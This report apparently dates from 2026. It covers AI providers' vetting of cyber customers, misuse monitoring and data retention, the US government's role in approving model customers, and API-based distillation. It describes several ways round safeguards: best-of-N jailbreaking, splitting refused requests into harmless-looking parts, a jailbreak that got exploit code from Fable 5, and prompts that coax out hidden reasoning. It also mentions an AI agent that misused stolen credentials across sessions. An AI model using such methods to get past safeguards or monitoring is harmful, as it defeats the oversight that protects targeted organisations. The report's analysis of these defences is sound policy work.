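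A customer's stated purpose gives the provider something to compare with later requests, but it proves little on its own, because a criminal can copy the description of a legitimate tester's work. The information available to the model usually doesn't show whether the server it is attacking belongs to a client who has agreed to the test. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it has to take their word for this. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that broader access would require more confidence about who users are, which systems they are targeting, and whether they have permission.

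An honest customer may also lose control of its account. An API key is a secret string of characters that a program sends with each request, and anyone who steals it can use the model in the customer's name. Anthropic requires members of all tiers to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will ban long-lived keys and require phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware key that works only on the genuine website. Red Team Access already requires this kind of login, along with company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks on staff.

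OpenAI announced that from 1 June 2026, individuals who use its most permissive cyber models would have to switch on its Advanced Account Security setting. Organisations can instead attest that their staff log in through a phishing-resistant system.

Anthropic enforces some of its requirements through software. According to its *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an API customer must attach its special access to a particular workspace and add the approved users to it. A workspace that fails a requirement gets no special access. If the customer exceeds its tier's limit on users, all its workspaces lose that access until the number is back within the limit. For other requirements, such as background checks, Anthropic relies on the customer's attestation. These measures make it more likely that the user is an approved employee, but an approved employee can still misuse the model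 on an approved laptop.

### The ban on training competing models

The standard commercial terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their services to build competing AI models. This is narrower than a ban on distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. The clause plainly covers a firm that trains a general-purpose chatbot on those answers, but probably not a bank that uses them to train a small program to sort its own mail. Cases in between depend on what counts as competing. The clause also binds only those who agreed to it, so if a customer gives the answers to another company, the provider may have a claim against the customer but probably has no contract with the other company.

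One way a provider can discover a breach is to look for odd patterns in a customer's requests. Someone building a training set tends to send very many requests in the same format, over a wide range of subjects. Vetting helps because 200,000 questions about school mathematics would look strange from a firm that described itself as a penetration tester. But a software company testing its own product with thousands of standard questions may produce similar traffic, so the pattern alone doesn't prove a breach.

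The provider can also examine a rival's finished model, which may repeat the teacher's unusual phrases or even give the teacher's name as its own. This suggests that the rival trained on the teacher's answers, but it doesn't identify the account that supplied them. The developer may not have sent any requests, since text from well-known models is common online and can end up in training data.

How long the provider keeps its records also affects how much of a customer's use it can review. Suppose a customer collects a million answers over a year, about 2,700 a day. A provider that deletes prompts and answers after 30 days never holds more than about 82,000 of those answers at once. Billing records would still show the volume, but not what the customer had asked.

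If a customer uses a model's answers to train a rival model, the provider's quickest remedy is to suspend the account. This stops further collection, but the customer keeps the saved answers and any model it has already trained. The provider can also sue for damages or ask a court to stop the use of the answers, but it would have to prove that they went into the rival model and what loss followed, while the defendant holds the training records. A judgment may have little effect if the rival is in a country whose courts won't enforce it. For a vetted customer, losing access and reputation is probably a stronger deterrent than a lawsuit. Anthropic's ownership rule partly makes up for the weakness of the clause against distillation, since refusing a likely distiller at the start is much easier than proving a breach afterwards.

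### Monitoring and confidential data

After approval, the provider can find misuse only if it can examine what the customer does, which is why Anthropic keeps requests and answers for 30 days. According to its *Covered Models*, Anthropic then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95%. A filter that checks each request separately may not flag any of them, but the repetition is obvious in a log. Attacks can also stretch over several sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec,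 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored data. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and the access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Many businesses still found this arrangement unacceptable. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under strict rules about who may see certain information, and they have to audit any new company that stores it and disclose that company to their own clients. Ansari adds that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy more directly than monitoring training runs does, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology.

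According to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, organisations with zero data retention could not join the cyber programme in the spring of 2026. In August, two months after Anthropic's retention rule took effect, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described it as a way to detect misuse across related interactions while preserving zero retention. The system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal instead of the customer's prompts.

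In September, Anthropic exempted eligible customers from its data retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1. The exemption was to last until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was ready, but Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw it earlier, including in response to misuse. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributed the change to pressure from business customers. Its headline overstates the change, since the requirement remained for customers who weren't eligible.

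Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer holds the encryption keys to the requests and answers in its own cloud account. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they alert the customer, whose own staff investigate. According to Pogorelec, the alert contains no prompts or answers, and nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations. The system entered public beta in late November. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers pay for the storage.

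This should work well if a bank employee loses an API key, because the bank wants to stop the thief and knows better than Anthropic which of its staff should be using the model and when. It also helps when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, since the customer has a strong reason to intervene.

But the alert goes to the customer, which may be the attacker. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether it receives a copy or suspends customers that ignore alerts, and it doesn't list distillation among the patterns its system looks for. OpenAI's design avoids the first weakness in theory because the signal goes to the provider, but in August OpenAI was still testing it with early customers. Providers depend more on approving the right customers when they can examine less after approval.

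If Anthropic sees a violation, it can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion. It can remove a member for using the model on behalf of clients without separate approval, which the testing firm would need for most of its business. This discretion lets Anthropic act quickly on evidence that might not satisfy a court, but an honest firm could lose an essential tool in the middle of a contract. The programme's published rules describe no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic. Withdrawing access prevents further use of the model, but the member would keep any exploit the model had already written.

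### Matching the check to the question

Both companies vet a customer for a broad field of work, such as cyber defence. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a finer system in which the check depends on the content of each answer. Its example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to help a virus evade the immune system. An attacker can exploit this ambiguity by splitting a request that a model would refuse into ordinary questions that it will answer.

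Under Wybitul's proposal, experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof a user needs for each. In the example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier assigns the model's answer to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the required credential. If not, the system can refuse and explain which verification the user needs. When the classifier is unsure, the system can allow the answer but log the exchange for review.

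Wybitul estimates that verifying users for moderate-risk content would cost under $2 each, paid once. The source, the identity service Stripe, lists a price "starting at $2", so the true figure is probably a little higher. Even at $5 each, verifying a million users would cost $5 million, which is not much for a leading AI company. The estimate covers only the ID check, which Wybitul expects mainly to deter people and leave a trail for investigators. High-risk content would require professional certificates, and Wybitul gives no price for checking them.

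The argument is strongest for questions that models now refuse. If providers ask for proof only in those cases, legitimate users can get answers they couldn't get before, and they lose nothing. Wybitul says safety need not suffer, because providers can make the requirements strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. But a biosafety certificate shows only that its holder is trained to handle dangerous material. A certified scientist with bad intentions would get answers that the model currently refuses to everyone.

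Requiring proof for questions that models now answer would inconvenience more people. Wybitul tried to estimate how many by searching the topics of a million Claude conversations for words related to pathogens, and 0.85% of the conversations matched. For comparison, an existing set of Anthropic filters wrongly refused about 0.5% of requests. Wybitul treats 0.85% as an upper bound on how often users would be asked for proof, since a real system would restrict only part of pathogen biology. But the conversations came from free and Pro users, so the figure leaves out business and API customers, among whom professional biologists are probably more common. The average also understates the effect on virologists, who would face the requirement constantly until they had the right certificate.

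Some customers could not qualify, because the required certificates don't exist in every country. Wybitul suggests approving these customers manually in the meantime, and also concedes that harmless work may require some dangerous knowledge, that classifiers make mistakes, and that linking people's identities to their questions creates a risk of surveillance.

Wybitul does not test the proposal experimentally but considers three ways to build it. Training a separate model for each kind of user would be secure but impractical, since a provider might need dozens. Putting sensitive knowledge in separate modules within a single model is so far only a theory. External filters are proven technology, but they are sometimes less capable than the model, and attackers can exploit the difference. Anthropic's verification programmes now use filters of this kind and adjust them for approved customers.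 These programmes show that the approach is workable as a product, but not how many attackers it stops.

The audit trail that Wybitul expects from ID checks also depends on how long the provider keeps its records. If an investigation began six weeks after an attack, Anthropic could probably still identify the account holder. But under its default rule, it would already have deleted the conversations unless its systems had flagged them in time or the law had required it to keep them.

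## How the US government came to influence the customer list

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself in April 2026. By October it was reviewing every application for its top cyber tier together with the US government, though Congress had passed no law requiring this. Officials gained their influence over the summer through a voluntary scheme, an export-control directive that shut down two of Anthropic's models, and requests to companies that had just seen the directive's effects.

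### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers and to set up classified cyber tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, uses these tests to decide which models count as covered frontier models.

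A developer that joined could ask whether its model qualified and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. It could also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that would receive the model early, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The access period in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

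In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although Fortune (2026) described them as a period before launch. The order does not limit how long the partners then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

The order's section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance approval for releasing a model. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

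### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a republished Bloomberg report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for everyone.

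Export controls normally keep goods, software and technical information from particular countries or users. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreign national receives controlled technology while in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

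Mayer Brown considers this use of the law unprecedented. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no source code or technology. Using a model through an API fits that description. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department doesn't already have this power, though legislators sometimes write a bill to settle a doubtful point. The regulation also concerns military intelligence in a few named countries, which does little to explain a ban on all foreigners.

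Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5. It sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. Because Lutnick withdrew the controls within weeks, the court may never rule on that argument.

Both the facts and the law were disputed. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

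If these results are right, the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got from models already on sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it tested only the flaws Amazon had reported, so a variation on the method might still have produced something more dangerous. But Anthropic says that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. A group of security executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

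Lutnick said he feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes a more specific worry, that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but relies on anonymous sources for the claim.

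### Two approved lists on one day

Two weeks after the directive, Lutnick restored some customers' access to Mythos 5. His letter of 26 June dropped the model's licence requirement for "certain trusted partners", as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. An annex named these organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and the exemption covered their foreign employees as well as Anthropic's. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline. Quartz (2026) reported roughly 100 approved organisations, although the article, published weeks after Fable 5's return, wrongly described that model as still restricted.

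The directive covered only foreign nationals, so it allowed Anthropic to keep serving any customer whose users were all American. In practice, Anthropic could not do this because it had no way to check nationality, and the annex became the customer list for Mythos 5.

On the same day, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, and two smaller models. No export directive applied to them. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. An earlier Quartz article (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, carried out the government's evaluation, and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer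 officials' questions.

Accounts differ on how much say officials had in choosing OpenAI's customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it just sent a list of names. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. An Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), also refers to approval in its headline. OpenAI's wording doesn't contradict these reports.

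### The conditions for lifting the controls

Lutnick withdrew the directive on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. Spencer Fane lists three commitments Anthropic made in return: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. None of these clearly gives officials a say over who can be a customer, though the "protocols" for releases could.

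Anthropic also trained a new filter with the government's help. The company reported that the filter blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The new filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. If the technique had never unlocked any special capability, as Anthropic maintained, the settlement left Fable's users with a slightly worse product and little extra security.

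Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to the US organisations approved on 26 June, but not to everyone who had used it before the directive. It said it was continuing to coordinate with the government to expand access to other Glasswing members in the US and abroad. The government therefore still had some influence over the customer list, although it had given up its legal order and no licence requirement remained in force.

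### Gold Eagle and the July dispute

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI models find. The June order had called for one to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and help distribute patches in order of priority. Officials said they would use Mythos and other closed models to find flaws through Gold Eagle, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*.

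The same week, CNBC reported that the government would now have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* attributes the report to two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the administration does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. Quartz also quotes the official: "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

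Gold Eagle is an odd body to hold this power because the order's description of the clearinghouse does not mention choosing customers. That task belongs to the voluntary framework, in a different section. CNBC's source may have confused the two, or officials may have given Gold Eagle a task that the order does not mention. At the end of July, the administration had still not issued guidance on how companies could work with Gold Eagle, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

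The broader claim that officials had a say in who received the strongest models is easier to believe. Lutnick had signed one list in June, OpenAI had shared another with the government, and Anthropic had said publicly that it was coordinating the expansion of Mythos 5. It is unclear whether companies needed formal approval for every partner or merely preferred not to act without it.

### The framework and the accord

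The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but didn't publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent edits to a draft in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune. Companies that hoped to become trusted partners could not read the rules that the largest developers had commented on.

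Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous accounts of a meeting on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the government's 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access, and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. Neither that article nor Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* establishes how the government would choose trusted partners or whether foreign governments could qualify.

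The secrecy soon drew complaints. On 9 September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Trump to publish the framework. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said trusted-partner status might be among the most sought-after in corporate America, and described confusion about the programme outside the administration. There is a security reason to keep the exact tests secret, since publishing them would help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. There seems to be less reason to keep electric utilities from knowing how to apply.

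On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. All four concern how a company supervises its models. None sets rules for choosing customers, and the accord neither confirmed nor ended the government's part in selecting them.

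### Who selects customers now

As of December 2026, the US government's influence on the customer list depends on the kind of access a customer wants. Its role is clearest in Specialized Access, Anthropic's top cyber tier, where it takes part in reviewing every application. That could give officials a veto, or only a chance to warn Anthropic about an applicant.

Anthropic publishes its own criteria for the two lower tiers and processes the applications itself. OpenAI does the same for Daybreak, including GPT-6 Cyber. Neither company's published criteria require an ordinary applicant to get government approval. CNBC reported in July that whole partner lists needed approval. If that was correct, the companies may since have agreed to a narrower arrangement, or officials may still see the lists in private.

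Access to a frontier model before its public release is the least transparent case. Under the June order, developers and the government can select the trusted partners together, but the rules for selecting them are in the unpublished framework. An organisation that wants this status has no published criteria to meet and no published way to challenge a refusal.

Much of the confusion comes from the fact that the government deals with the same companies in three capacities.

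| Role | What officials do | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Measure a model's abilities and try to get past its safeguards | CAISI's work on GPT-5.6 Sol and on Fable 5's filters |
| Customer | Use the model for the government's own work | Searching for software flaws with Mythos through Gold Eagle |
| Approver | Decide, or help decide, who else may use the model | Lutnick's annex of 26 June; joint review for Specialized Access |

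A tester needs access to the model and its safeguards but doesn't need to know who the other customers are. A company can therefore submit a model for testing without giving up control over its customer list, and a report that the government "reviewed" a model doesn't show who chose the buyers. The government's role as a customer is also growing. Three days after the June order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to give their own staff broad access to the most advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

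The government's roles can conflict. An agency that uses Mythos to find unknown flaws has an advantage while few others have the model, which could make it slower to approve other customers. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, so a developer that submits a model for testing shows the model's weaknesses to the department that can shut off foreign access. No public evidence shows that either conflict has affected a decision, but the secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

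### Whether the arrangement is voluntary

The White House can point to its order, which does not authorise a mandatory licence, and to the official's statement that companies decide for themselves. OpenAI presented the GPT-5.6 preview as its own choice, calling it the strongest path to wider availability within weeks. Nobody has produced evidence that officials threatened the company with a directive.

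Officials may not have needed to threaten developers, who had seen what happened to Anthropic. Suppose officials ask a developer to start with 50 approved customers and open the model to everyone three weeks later. If it refuses and launches anyway, it risks a letter like the one Anthropic received, which took effect immediately. Anthropic waited two weeks before it could serve its first approved customers again, and Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks. Taking a model away from customers who depend on it does more damage than making them wait, so even a modest chance of such a letter makes the limited launch look like the better choice.

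Cooperation did not protect Anthropic from the directive either. The government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved the launch, according to a person close to the company quoted in a Reuters report that teiss republished. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the directive had not gone through interagency review and did not have to. One department could therefore halt a model after other officials had cleared it.

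The threat of another directive has limits, though. No court has tested the legal theory behind the first one, and the theory conflicts with the department's past advice. Four House members from both parties demanded an explanation from Lutnick, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Sam Liccardo, one of the four. The administration also wanted a quick resolution. InfoQ (2026) quotes David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return to general release "as soon as possible". Stronger evidence would make a second directive easier to defend, but it would probably face a better-prepared lawsuit.

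Taking part is voluntary in the narrow sense that no rule compels it, but refusing carries a risk that few companies would want to take. That risk gives officials the most influence over new models with strong hacking abilities, where a security argument for a directive would be most plausible. They have much less influence over models for ordinary business use, where a threat to invoke national security would not be very credible.

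### The case for official selection, and the objections

Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service has penetrated a particular company, or which systems an adversary is preparing to attack, but they often can't share this with developers such as Anthropic or OpenAI. If officials help choose the customers, they can act on that knowledge without disclosing it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) argues more generally that advances in AI raise new security concerns that call for coordinated action, and that the government should partner with private innovators.

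A developer's commercial interests may also lead it to choose the wrong customers. The first Glasswing members included some of the world's richest technology companies. The June order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that agencies should help to obtain cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. These organisations are poor sales prospects, but an attack on them could do great harm, and officials could in principle put them ahead of bigger spenders. The list of 26 June favoured organisations that, by Anthropic's description, run and defend critical infrastructure. Without published criteria, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the government chose them for their need or their influence.

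OpenAI let officials select its customers but objected to the practice. It wrote in June that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the users, companies, cyber defenders and foreign partners who need them. OpenAI has a commercial reason to object, since it loses sales while a model is in limited preview, but the point about defenders doesn't depend on that motive. While organisations wait for access, flaws that Sol could have found stay open in their systems.

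Sacks, who had left the White House post by July, feared that delays would help foreign rivals. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test, he wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." His argument is strongest when a rival model has the same dangerous ability as the American one, because restricting the American model then protects nobody. However, a single test result does not establish that Kimi K3 has such an ability.

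Other critics accept that the government should have a role but object to how it has used its powers. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance. Tech Policy Press described export controls as a blunt tool. Even Anthropic, which the directive hurt most, wrote on the day it arrived that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

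A more modest improvement would not need a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish a control based on them, so that every developer would know which models need a licence. The government would still have to publish separate criteria for trusted partners before a hospital or a bank could tell whether it qualified.

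## How rivals distil a model through its API

A rival that distils a model through its API has only the prompts it sent and the text that came back. How useful that text is depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked examples, each a prompt with a good reply. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A distiller can use a stronger model's output in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and sometimes towards the end of pretraining.

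### Imitating the teacher's answers

The simplest method is to save the teacher's answers and use them for supervised fine-tuning. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose $x$ is a faulty database query and $y$ is the teacher's repair, made up of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$. The training software looks for student weights $\theta$ that make the following sum, taken over all the saved pairs, as large as possible:

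$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token after seeing the faulty query and the repair up to that point. A token adds −1.61 to the sum if the student gives it a probability of 20%, and −0.22 at 80%. Training therefore teaches the student to give each token of the teacher's answers a higher probability.

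A developer that distils its own model can use more information, because at every step the teacher calculates a probability for every token it might write next. Suppose it gives JOIN 70%, WHERE 25%, and everything else 5%. A saved answer contains just one of these, probably JOIN, and doesn't show that WHERE was a reasonable alternative. With the full list of probabilities $p_T$, the developer can train the student to match all of them by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

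$$\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. This is what "knowledge distillation" meant when Google researchers introduced it in 2015. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models, explained in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this is impossible with models behind an API, because they don't expose the information it requires. People now use "distillation" to mean something closer to buying synthetic training data.

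Training on text and matching probabilities both aim to make the student predict like the teacher. If a distiller asked for the same repair 1,000 times, about 700 replies would have JOIN at that point and about 250 would have WHERE, and training on all of them would push the student towards the teacher's probabilities. But the distiller would need many requests to learn what a single list of probabilities would have shown. According to *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, matching probabilities limits which models a developer can pair, since two models may divide text into different tokens. Training on text avoids this limit because the distiller can divide the text again into the student's tokens.

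### Reasoning traces, grades and tasks

Providers usually hide the reasoning traces that distillers most want, so distillers try to get the model to write out its reasoning again. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts in which the Chinese company DeepSeek gave Claude a finished response and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it. The result may differ from Claude's actual reasoning, but for training that matters less than whether the steps are sound and lead to the right answer.

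Distillers can also submit their own reasoning and ask the teacher to criticise and improve it. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a separate method because the corrections reveal how the teacher organises a solution.

The teacher's grades are useful in reinforcement learning because a program can check whether code passes its tests, but can't easily check whether a legal memo is good. A distiller can write a rubric of perhaps ten criteria for a good memo, have the teacher mark the student's attempts against it, and use the marks as rewards. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude in this way. The distiller can also ask the teacher to explain its marking, and then train a grader of its own on the explanations. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* describes a related technique, in which a developer obtains ranked pairs of responses and uses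 them to work out a reward for the better kind.

A teacher model can also write the tasks. A programming task might consist of a broken program, a description of what it should do, and tests that a correct repair must pass. Anthropic said that some distillers wanted tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. A rival that has such a set can keep using it without querying the teacher again, because the tests grade the answers.

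Reinforcement learning, however, trains the student model on its own attempts at tasks, which the teacher can't supply. Lambert points out that generating these attempts takes most of the computing power. A distiller can get tasks and grades from somebody else's model, but still needs enough chips to run its own model through those tasks many times.

A developer can also use a strong model for more mundane work, such as cleaning up existing data, removing bad examples or translating good ones. Lambert thinks most distillation is like this, with the model using many tokens to produce a few good ones for training.

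### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's output from more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and the companies reached it through proxy services, which resell access from accounts they control.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | Anthropic's stated grounds for naming it |
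|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use and coordination of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

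MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1%. The average account made only about 700 exchanges.

DeepSeek's political questions were about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

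Anthropic said that it had "high confidence" in all three attributions, based on correlated IP addresses and the evidence in the table, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check them. The evidence also shows who sent the requests more clearly than who ordered them. Lambert guessed that a small team did the DeepSeek work and that much of the company's training organisation didn't know about it.

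OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, reported distillation attempts that winter. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter to two senators in which the company blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, well above the February total for all three companies. The operators targeted Claude's coding ability, according to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.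 The reports of the letter contain less about Anthropic's grounds for attribution than the February post did, so the case against Alibaba is harder to assess.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advisory AA26-251A. They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The details below come mainly from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

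| Company | American models it allegedly used | What it allegedly wanted them for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 previews; GPT-4 variants and GPT-5; Grok 4 | R1 and V3: legal work, written reasoning, agents that call functions |
| Moonshot AI | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 and other Claude, GPT and Gemini models | Kimi K2 and K3: software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning |
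| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Qwen: customer service and agents |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet and Opus, Gemini | M2: reasoning traces and data for reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5; several GPT-5 variants | Step 4: coding and agents |
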